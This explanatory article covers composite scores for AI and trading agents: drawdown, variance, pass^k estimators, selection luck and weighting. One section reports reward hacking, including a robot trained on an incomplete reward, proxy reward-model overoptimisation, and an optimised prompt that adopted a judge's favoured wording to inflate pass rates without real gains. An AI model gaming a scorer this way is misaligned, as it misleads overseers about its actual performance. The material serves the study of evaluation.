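# Composite evaluation metrics that reward consistency, and how they are gamed in AI training

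## What is a composite score, and why include consistency in it?

A composite score combines several measurements of performance into one number. Benchmark designers, competition organisers and people who train AI systems build such scores because one measurement alone, usually the total gain, can rank the wrong agent first. Many composite scores include a measure of consistency, which is how similar an agent's results are across time periods or repeated attempts. An agent with steady results can then rank above one with a single lucky spike.

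An agent is any system that acts and gets results, such as a trading program or a language model working through tasks. Suppose two agents each work for ten periods. Agent A gains 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. Agent B gains −2, −1, 0, −3, 24, −1, 0, −2, 1, 0. B has the higher total, 16 to A's 15, but only because of its fifth period. Without their best periods, A would still have gained 13, while B would have lost 8.

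| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 15 | 16 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 7.55 |
| Total minus drawdown minus standard deviation | 14.5 | 2.45 |
| Total without the best period | 13 | −8 |

The maximum drawdown is the largest fall of the running total from a peak to a later low. B's is 6, because its total falls from 0 to −6 over the first four periods, and its later fall from 18 to 15 is smaller. The definition has to fix the starting point, because counting only from the end of the first period, when B is at −2, would give 4. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one period's result and the agent's own average. Total gain, drawdown and standard deviation are the score's components, and the formula that combines them into one number, here plain subtraction, is its aggregation rule. Under that rule A wins by about 12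 points.

### What each component detects

Total gain measures whether the agent achieved anything, regardless of how the gain came about. A single lucky gain of 24 adds as much to the total as a gain of 2 in each of twelve periods.

Drawdown measures the worst stretch that a backer of the agent would have had to endure. A backer of B with a reserve of 5 would have run out of money in the fourth period, before B earned the 24. Unlike the other two components, drawdown also depends on order. Moving B's 24 to the first period leaves the total and the standard deviation unchanged, but the running total then falls from 24 to 15, so the drawdown is 9 and the composite score drops from 2.45 to −0.55. This dependence on order makes sense if the periods follow one another in time. If they are ten unrelated tasks listed in an arbitrary order, the drawdown partly reflects that order. Drawdown is also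 useless on its own as a measure of merit, since an agent that does nothing has a drawdown of 0, the same as A.

The standard deviation measures only how steady the results are, so a poor agent can score well on it. An agent that loses exactly 1 in every period has a standard deviation of 0, which makes it steadier than A, even though it finishes at −10. The standard deviation also treats a jump upwards like a fall. B's best period, the 24, accounts for 88 percent of its squared deviations, so most of B's penalty for instability comes from that period. Users who are concerned only about losses can use a measure such as the Sortino ratio, which divides the return by a deviation calculated from the losing periods alone.

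Published scores for AI agents follow a similar pattern. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave language models $100,000 each to trade twenty large American stocks in a simulated market, using real prices and news from March to June 2025. It measured each model's final return, maximum drawdown and Sortino ratio. It then converted each measure into a z-score, which is how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average of all the models, and averaged the three, with a larger drawdown counting against the model. Kimi-K2 took first place with a return of 1.9 percent and a drawdown of 11.8 percent. Qwen3-235B-Think earned more, 2.5 percent, but had a drawdown of 14.9 percent and came fourth.

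Qwen3-235B-Think may not really earn more than Kimi-K2. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and report a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points around Kimi-K2's return, nearly three times the gap between the two models. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) recommends ranking two models only when their gap exceeds the spread between repeated runs, a rule of thumb that statistical tests for luck make more exact. Ten periods are also too few to tell whether B's 24 was luck or the first sign that B can occasionally produce large wins.

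Some statisticians prefer not to combine the components at all. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries on matters such as innovation, describes the dispute. Supporters of composites point out that the public finds one number easier to read than many. Opponents consider the weights arbitrary and would stop at a good set of separate measures. The handbook warns that a composite may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent, and it asks that readers be able to break the composite down into its components. In the example, counting both penalties at full weight was an arbitrary choice. It makes little difference there, because A wins as long as the penalties count for more than about 8 percent of that weight, but when the scores are closer, the weights can decide the winner.

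### When a spike is what one wants

For some purposes B is the better agent. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) wanted a language model to beat the best known solution to a single scientific or engineering problem, and they kept training the model on that problem while it made its attempts. In one task the model had to write the fastest possible kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. It produced 512 candidates at each of 50 steps, 25,600 in all, and only the fastest mattered. The best one ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

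Ordinary training suits this goal badly because raising the average reward can push the model towards safe attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore trained the model to raise the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward for an attempt and β sets how strongly the best attempts count. With β = 1, this formula gives A about 1.6 and B about 21.7 over the ten periods above. As β increases, the ranking gets closer to comparing only the best results.

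This is reasonable because a failed attempt uses little besides computing time, and anyone can rerun the winning kernel and time it. B's 24 would deserve the same treatment if it left behind something its owner could keep and check, such as a proof or a design. But a trading profit leaves its owner with only the money and no assurance of making another profit.

When an agent works unattended, such as answering customers or managing a portfolio overnight, nobody is there to pick its best attempt and discard the rest, so every attempt affects its users. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness (how the agent copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the consequences are when it does). According to the paper, more capable agents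 are not automatically more reliable, so evaluators have to measure reliability separately.

The reason to include a worst-loss component is that some failures are far worse than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and some are catastrophic. An average over many runs can look fine even if one run was catastrophic. A worst-loss component makes the score reflect that catastrophe, but only if it happened during the test. A's drawdown of 0 over ten periods is weak evidence about a disaster that happens once in a thousand periods.

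### How the use of a score changes the pressure on it

People use composite scores to evaluate a finished system, choose among several, or train one. The formula can be the same in each case, but each use places very different demands on it. A few machine learning terms help explain why.

A policy is the rule, learned or fixed, that an agent uses to choose its actions or a model uses to choose its answers. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an agent can learn a policy by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new situation. The training algorithm changes the policy to increase the reward. The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The composite score for A and B is also a proxy, because its user wants an agent that will do well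 next year but has only ten past periods to calculate the score from.

Evaluating a finished system puts the least optimization pressure on a proxy, because the agent has already acted and the score doesn't change it. If the formula is flawed, the evaluator rates the agent too high or too low.

Selecting the agent with the highest score favors errors that raise the score. If agents have no skill and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a spike like B's, someone who tests one agent will probably see nothing special. Someone who tests a hundred and keeps the one with the highest total has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one spike. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) formalizes this for researchers who report only the best of K attempts. If the attempts bring gains X₁ to X_K, the reported gain is the maximum of them, and its typical size grows with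 K even though no single attempt has improved. Including stability in a composite score reduces the advantage of a lucky spike like B's, but selection can still favor luck, because some of the many agents will have had a steady run by chance.

The same thing happens inside a single system when it draws n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n. As Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, this can exploit a scorer's mistakes without any learning, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer overrates. The effect is limited because best-of-n can return only answers the model already produces occasionally. Wahi cites a bound on how far the returned answers can move from the model's ordinary ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of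 how much they differ, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 3.6 for a hundred.

Training has no such limit unless the developer adds one. Each round shifts the policy towards whatever scored higher, so an answer that the original model would almost never have given can become the trained model's usual answer, even if the proxy overrates it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot. Its owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values them equally, but the reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen receives a reward of 0. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, it receives 1, but the owner has one clean room instead of two. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while performance on the true goal falls. It can happen without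 the robot understanding the flaw, because training keeps behavior that scores well. An incomplete reward doesn't always have this effect. If the reward had counted the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no change that raised it could have reduced the number of clean rooms.

Researchers define reward hacking somewhat differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison. By that definition, a model that improves a great deal and then loses half of that gain is not yet hacking its reward, though its developer would surely want to know about the loss.

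Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target, which can happen in several distinct ways. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that economists had estimated statistical relations between the amount of money in an economy, incomes and interest rates, which broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The breakdown was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He first stated the law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975.

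A proxy can still be a useful target. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Gao and colleagues optimised against a learned reward model, the proxy, and tracked quality with a second, "gold" reward model. The gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, though the curves had different shapes. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment does not show where the peak would be for human judges. It does suggest that moderate optimisation for an imperfect score can improve quality, but that the score alone will not show when to stop.

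Training is not always more dangerous than milder methods. Wahi points out that a policy can move far in directions where the scorer is accurate, while a small change can be enough to reach a nearby mistake. In one production system Wahi describes, an automatic procedure revised a model's written instructions but not its weights. The new instructions adopted vocabulary favoured by the AI judge that graded the model's explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

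## How can steady performance be told apart from luck?

An agent's results are a sample. The same agent would have produced different numbers if it had traded in other months or started from another random seed, so every component of a composite score has some error. The error in the mean depends on how steady the results are. If n independent results have mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is s/√n, which is roughly how far x̄ typically lies from the average the agent would reach over an unlimited number of periods.

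In the ten-period example, agent A's mean of 1.5 has a standard error of 0.17, while agent B's mean of 1.6 has a standard error of 2.5. A's mean is about nine standard errors above zero, which would almost never happen by luck. An agent with no skill would often do as well as B, whose mean is less than one standard error above zero. When results vary less, an evaluator needs fewer of them to establish that an agent is good. The calculation assumes that the periods are independent and include the kinds of events the agent will meet later.

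### Measures of gain, loss and stability

In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the agent's results, r is the return on a risk-free investment such as a Treasury bill, and m is the lowest return the user will accept, often 0.

| Measure | Formula | Effect of one very large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n | Rises |
| Standard deviation | s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/n) | Rises, which counts against the agent |
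| Interquartile range | 75th percentile − 25th percentile | Barely changes |
| Conditional value at risk at level α | Mean of the worst share α of results | None, unless the gain replaces a bad result |
| Sharpe ratio | (x̄ − r)/s | Can fall |
| Sortino ratio | (x̄ − m)/d, where d = √(Σ min(xᵢ − m, 0)²/n) | Rises |
| Calmar ratio | Annual return/maximum drawdown | Rises |

Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 instead of n when they estimate a standard deviation from a sample, which makes the estimate slightly larger. The standard errors above include that correction.

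The Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation, so it can also penalise an upward spike. If one of A's gains had been 24 instead of 2, its Sharpe ratio (with r = 0) would have dropped from 3 to 0.55, although A would have earned more in that period and the same in the others. As a single spike grows, the ratio approaches 1/√(n − 1), which is one third for ten periods. A huge spike therefore lowers an agent's ratio if it was above that value and raises it if it was below. An agent can also manipulate its Sharpe ratio by giving up its best gains to raise it, which is one of several ways to game the metric.

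The Sortino and Calmar ratios avoid this penalty but work poorly on short records. A had no losing period and no drawdown, so both denominators are zero and neither ratio is defined. When a record has only one or two losses, those losses determine almost the whole ratio.

Conditional value at risk, which investors also call expected shortfall, is the average of the worst fraction α of results. With α = 0.2, B's value is the mean of its two worst periods, −3 and −2, or −2.5. The interquartile range leaves out these two results, along with the best ones, so by that measure B looks nearly as steady as A.

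### Repeated attempts at the same task

Tests of AI agents often record only whether each attempt succeeded. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The probability that all k succeed, pass^k, is p^k. Evaluators don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the successes c, and estimate

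pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain only successes. For pass@k it is the share that contain at least one. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose two agents each succeed in 50 percent of their attempts. Agent C always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass^4 is 50 percent. Agent D solves each task half the time, so its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. An evaluator who raised the overall success rate to the fourth power would get 6.25 percent for both.

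Whether C or D is the better agent depends on how it is used. D's pass@4 is 93.75 percent, against 50 percent for C, so D is more useful to someone who can check each answer and try again. Someone who has to rely on the first answer would rather have C, provided they can find out which tasks it solves.

Small samples make pass^k easy to misread. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at one task. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those attempts, and only one contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use this example and interpret the 2.2 percent as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8 percent.

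The gap arises because the estimator draws from the ten recorded attempts without putting any back. After it draws seven successes, one success and two failures remain, so the eighth draw has only a one in three chance of being a success. A new attempt by the agent would still succeed 80 percent of the time.

The estimator is nevertheless unbiased: it is right on average over many evaluations. With a true success rate of 80 percent, ten attempts bring ten successes 10.7 percent of the time, and the estimate is then 100 percent. Nine successes, which happen 26.8 percent of the time, give an estimate of 20 percent, and eight, which happen 30.2 percent of the time, give 2.2 percent. Anything lower gives 0. Weighted by how often they occur, these estimates average 16.8 percent, the true value. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives 28.7 percent on average, which is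 far too high. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this happens because the power curve bends upwards, so a lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the unbiased estimator's errors largely cancel out, but the simpler method's upward bias remains. With one task and ten attempts, both estimates typically miss the true value by about 30 percentage points, so an interval represents the result better. At the 95 percent confidence level, eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 49 to 94 percent, and therefore a pass^8 from 0.3 to 63 percent. Ten successes in ten give an estimated pass^8 of 100 percent with an estimated standard error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish that the agent always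 succeeds.

### Luck in choosing the best candidate

We can calculate how much luck helps the best of many candidates. If 100 candidates have no skill and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 1.5 for 10 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. Because it grows so slowly, a rough count of the candidates is enough to correct for luck, but it is a serious mistake to judge the winner as if it had been the only candidate.

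An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of daily returns has a standard error of about 1. The best of 100 worthless trading strategies will therefore show a ratio of about 2.5, which many investors would consider excellent.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials by raising the bar that the winning strategy has to clear. They first calculate the ratio that luck alone would be expected to give the best of N independent trials:

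SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For N = 100 the expression in square brackets is about 2.5. They then compare the winner's ratio, SR, with this benchmark:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

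T is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The skewness g₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis g₄ measures how common extreme returns are. Both Sharpe ratios must use the same time unit as the returns, so daily returns need daily ratios. Rare large losses make the skewness negative and the kurtosis high, which enlarges the denominator and makes a good ratio less convincing.

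For example, a strategy might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 250 trading days, with normally distributed returns. If it was the only strategy anyone tried, SR₀ is 0 and the formula gives 99 percent. If it was the best of 100 that differed only by luck, the formula gives about 49 percent, because the result is almost exactly what luck would produce. To reach 95 percent, the winner would need an annual ratio of about 4.2. Each percentage is how often a strategy whose true ratio was SR₀ would have done worse than the one observed, not the probability that the observed strategy has skill.

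The correction depends on an accurate count of independent trials, N. The count will be too low if researchers discard failed strategies without recording them, and too high if they treat 100 slight variations of one strategy as 100 independent trials. CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, finds the correction rather cumbersome compared with Sharpe's original formula. Harvey (2013) instead proposes reducing the reported Sharpe ratio by a "haircut" that depends on the number of tests, and also gives a minimum profit that a strategy should reach before anyone calls it significant.

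### What reinforcement learning researchers found

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into these problems before anyone tested language-model agents. Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds can produce very different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory book, calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed seven measures of such variation in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They used the interquartile range to measure the spread of results and conditional value at risk to measure the risk of bad ones, both over time within one training run, between training runs, and between repeated trials of a finished policy. Within a training run, they used two measures of risk, one for sudden drops and one, based on the drawdown, for long declines.

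They chose the interquartile range over the standard deviation because training results are often far from normally distributed, with many clustered near the starting level and many others near the final level. To measure spread over time, they used the changes from one evaluation to the next, so that steady improvement would not count as instability.

Chan and colleagues then trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robot-control tasks. Two of them, SAC and TD3, roughly tied for the best median performance. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but the finished policies of both were relatively unreliable. On 60 Atari video games, the algorithm Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN scored better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari comparisons rest on only five training runs per game, so the worst fifth of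 the runs is a single run.

They recommended reporting all seven measures separately. Later studies such as *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) build on these measures, but not all studies keep them separate. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of simulated epidemic control, merges spread and risk into one reliability score.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined how far published comparisons could be trusted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an algorithm gets only two to three hours of play. They then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a researcher with only a few runs would have reported. Most earlier papers had used three or five. They found that researchers needed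 50 to 100 runs for the median score across games, the usual summary at the time, rather than the 20 or 30 that many considered sufficient.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues also found selection luck in how scores were reported. The developers of the CURL algorithm had reported maximum scores instead of scores at the end of training, and CURL appeared to beat an older algorithm called DER. When they scored DER in the same way as CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

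Since few laboratories can afford 100 runs, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes a summary that needs fewer, the interquartile mean. The researcher pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. One game with extremely high scores can dominate the ordinary mean, but not the interquartile mean. The median resists such outliers too, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it, whereas the interquartile mean would drop sharply.

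To show the remaining uncertainty, they recommended a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a computer randomly draws as many runs as the researcher has, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the summary and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. On Atari 100k, this worked well with about ten or more runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow. When they applied their methods to another popular set of control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they supposedly improved on.

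The interquartile mean works well for comparing typical performance, but it is a poor component of a reliability score because it discards the worst quarter of the runs, which a user worried about failure needs to know about.

### Randomness in tests of AI agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found the same problem in tests of language-model agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses automated tests to check the agent's solutions. Most papers run an agent once on each problem and report the share it solved. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

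Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so these ranges are about what normal random variation would produce. At the median standard deviation, two identical agents tested once each would differ by 3 points or more in about one comparison out of six. Someone who ran an unchanged agent ten times and published the best run would gain about 2.3 points over the average run.

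Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread between runs, which stayed the same or grew in all six pairings of model and scaffold. In theory the model always picks the most likely next word at that setting, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. In one case, two runs of the same model wrote identical text for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

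Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs each agent needs for a comparison to detect a given improvement. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference, the number is at least 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)². The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists.

| True improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
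|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The entries of one or two runs are optimistic because they hold only if the evaluator already knows σ, which can't be estimated from a single run.

Their results for repeated attempts show how much agents can differ in consistency. DeepSWE-preview, with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4 percent of problems on a single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. Devstral-2, with a simpler scaffold, solved 63.5 percent on a single attempt, 76.2 percent at least once in five and 49.1 percent every time. If Devstral-2 had been equally likely to solve each problem, like agent D, its pass^5 would have been only about 10 percent.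 It behaved more like agent C, solving a large set of problems almost every time.

An inconsistent agent is harder to measure because its score varies between runs. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, agent C would score exactly 50 percent every time, while agent D's score would vary with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

More runs only settle how well an agent does on the tasks in the benchmark. A user usually wants to know how it will do on other, similar tasks, and for that question the choice of tasks adds uncertainty of its own. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

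τ²/M + q/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness of a single attempt. Additional attempts shrink only the second term, while additional tasks shrink both.

One simulation used 20 tasks whose true success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 48 percent. An evaluator who treated all 400 attempts as independent would report a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for estimating average performance on new tasks was 7.3 points. Even unlimited attempts at 20 such tasks would leave an expected standard error of about 6.5 points, while one attempt at each of 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5. Adding tasks therefore improves an estimate of average performance more than repeating them does, but pass^k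 still requires at least k attempts at each task.

The formula assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the population the user cares about. Few benchmarks are built that way, and Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that more attempts cannot fix an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

They then applied the framework to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, using about 500 business tasks in five areas. The average success rate rose in every area, from 4 points in retail to 15 in banking support. The two versions did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, at pass@5 or pass@20, but the estimates of pass^k rose more noticeably. Training seems mostly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which can't be seen from the average success rate alone. Even in banking support, where the average rose most,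 the model got worse on 28 tasks while improving on 69, though some of those changes will be noise.

### Why worst cases need more data than averages

A worst-case measure is harder to estimate precisely than a mean because it depends on only a few of the results. The conditional value at risk for the worst 5 percent of 100 results is an average of five numbers. If results follow a normal distribution, estimating it as precisely as the mean takes about 6 times as many results, or about 21 times as many for the worst 1 percent. The gap is probably larger for agent failures, which are heavy-tailed, and one more catastrophe can change the estimate completely. Bootstrap intervals help little, because resampling can't produce a result worse than the worst one recorded.

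If a failure has never occurred, the record gives only an upper limit on its rate. After n independent trials without a failure, the upper 95 percent limit is about 3/n. To show that a disaster happens less than once in 1,000 trials, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without one. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent.

Maximum drawdown can only stay the same or grow as a record gets longer. If an agent's gains and losses are pure noise, a record four times as long will have roughly twice the drawdown. An agent with a long history can therefore look riskier than a newcomer just because it has had more time to have a bad stretch. Measuring more often has a similar effect, because it catches short dips that would otherwise be missed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing their drawdown measure only between experiments that evaluate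 the agent equally often. The records should also be equally long.

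## How are the criteria combined, and what do the weights do?

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether agent A or agent B is better. B gained slightly more in total, while A had no drawdown and much steadier results. To rank them, someone has to decide how much extra gain, if any, makes up for a given drawdown. That decision is part of the aggregation rule, even if the rule has no visible weights.

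### Which rules let a gain make up for a loss?

The table applies six common rules to A and B. The geometric mean and the minimum require components on a common scale where higher is better. For these two rules, the gain score is the total gain divided by 20, and the safety score is 1 minus the maximum drawdown divided by 10. A scores 0.75 for gain and 1 for safety, and B scores 0.8 for gain and 0.4 for safety.

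| Rule | Can a gain on one component buy off a loss on another? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes, at a fixed rate and without limit | A wins unless the penalties have a very low weight |
| Ratio of mean to standard deviation | Yes, in proportion | A wins, 3 to 0.21 |
| Geometric mean | Yes, but nothing makes up for a zero | A wins, 0.87 to 0.57 |
| Minimum | No | A wins, 0.75 to 0.4 |
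| Limit on drawdown, then highest total | Not for an agent over the limit | A wins if the limit is below 6, otherwise B |
| Strict priority | No | B wins if total gain comes first, A if drawdown does |

Most published composites are weighted sums, which multiply each component by a weight and add the results. A large enough gain in other components will outweigh a bad score in one, no matter how bad it is.

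A ratio of mean to standard deviation needs no weights. An agent whose results vary twice as much needs twice the mean to keep its score. But the ratio ignores the size of the gains, so if all of A's gains were a hundred times smaller, its ratio would still be 3. The ratio also wrongly ranks the more erratic of two agents higher when both have the same negative mean. If both lose 1 per period on average, an agent with a standard deviation of 1 scores −1, while an agent with a standard deviation of 10 scores −0.1.

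The geometric mean of two components is the square root of their product. Doubling one component makes up for halving the other, so the same improvement raises the mean more when it is made in the weaker component. If B improved its safety score by 0.1, its geometric mean would rise by 0.07, but adding 0.1 to its gain score would raise it by only 0.03. An ordinary average would rise by 0.05 either way. The OECD handbook concludes that a geometric mean gives countries more reason to work on their weak areas. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes how the United Nations adopted one for its Human Development Index in 2010 so that a country could not fully make up for poor health with high income.

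With the minimum, only the weakest component counts. There are no explicit weights, but the scale chosen for each component affects the ranking as a weight would. If the safety score reached zero at a drawdown of 100 instead of 10, B would score 0.94 for safety. Its weakest component would then be its gain score of 0.8, and it would beat A. B would also win on the geometric mean, though only by 0.001.

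A threshold excludes agents that fail a requirement and ranks the rest by another measure. With a drawdown limit of 5, B is excluded regardless of its total. With a limit of 10, B's drawdown doesn't affect its rank, and B wins because its total is higher. Thresholds suit absolute requirements, such as a backer's reserve. But near the limit, measurement error can determine whether an agent passes.

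Under a strict priority (lexicographic) order, the evaluator compares agents on the most important component and uses the next one only to break ties. If avoiding drawdown comes first, an agent that does nothing beats one that earns 1,000 with a drawdown of 0.1. Exact ties are rare when measurements are precise, so the lower components seldom matter. Rounding the first component coarsely creates more ties and gives the lower components more influence, but the rounding width then acts as a weight.

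### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose a score is the total gain minus w times the sum of the drawdown and the standard deviation, where w is a penalty weight. A then scores 15 − 0.5w and B scores 16 − 13.55w. B has 1 more point of gain and 13.05 more points of penalties before weighting, so they tie when w is 1/13.05, or about 0.077. B wins below that weight and A wins above it.

At w = 0.077, a gain of 0.077 points offsets one more point of drawdown. In any weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is how much one component must rise to offset a one-point fall in the other. This ratio doesn't measure importance, although people often choose weights as if it did. In a common procedure, experts distribute 100 points among the components, giving more to those they consider important. This determines how much of one component offsets another, but the experts usually don't look at the components'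 units.

The effect of a weight depends heavily on the units of the criteria. If the evaluator uses mean gain per period instead of total gain, A and B stay in the same order on gain, but the weight at which their scores tie moves to 0.0077. With w = 0.05, B scores 15.32 to A's 14.98 when the formula uses total gain, but A scores 1.48 to B's 0.92 when it uses mean gain. A reader who knows only that drawdown "has a weight of 0.05" can't tell how severe the penalty is. The same applies to weighted sums that developers use as training rewards.

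### Why standardising does not solve the problem

A z-score expresses each component in standard deviations of the entrants' results instead of its original units. How much gain on one component offsets a given loss on another therefore depends on who else takes part.

Suppose agent P scores 10 for return and 0 for stability, and agent Q scores 0 for return and 10 for stability. If they are the only entrants, the sums of their z-scores are both 0. A third entrant can break the tie, and its results determine which of the two ranks higher.

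| Third entrant (return, stability) | P's sum | Q's sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| (−90, 5) | −0.41 | 1.82 |
| (5, −90) | 1.82 | −0.41 |

When the third entrant has a return of −90, the standard deviation of the returns is about 45, compared with 4.1 for stability. P's ten-point lead in return is worth 0.22 standard deviations, while Q's ten-point lead in stability is worth 2.45. One point of stability now counts as much as 11 points of return. The winner changes even though P and Q have not changed and the third entrant finishes last in both cases.

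Other ways of putting components on a common scale have the same weakness. If the evaluator scores the worst result on each component as 0 and the best as 1, or adds up the entrants' ranks, Q still wins in the first case and P in the second. Economists who study voting call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. An evaluator can prevent it by fixing the scale in advance, for example by scoring a return of 0 as 0 and a return of 20 as 1, whatever the entrants achieve. The exchange rate between components is then constant and visible, but someone still has to choose it.

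The OECD handbook notes that z-scores give extreme results a greater effect on a composite. This is a drawback for a score meant to reward steadiness. According to the handbook, the aggregation rule can correct for it, for example by leaving out the best and worst scores on individual indicators.

### Stated weights and actual influence

Even with a fixed scale, a component's weight may be a poor guide to its effect on the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues measure that effect as the share of the composite's variation that would disappear, on average, if the component were the same for everyone. When the component and the composite are linearly related, this share equals their squared correlation.

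The paper illustrates the measure with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, each with a weight of one third. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have an influence of 0.78, and teaching and administration have 0.016 each. Standardising the scores makes the three influences equal. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, their influence rises to 0.66 each and that of publications is only 0.23, even though the weights are still equal. A good researcher who neglects teaching and administration will then get a low rating.

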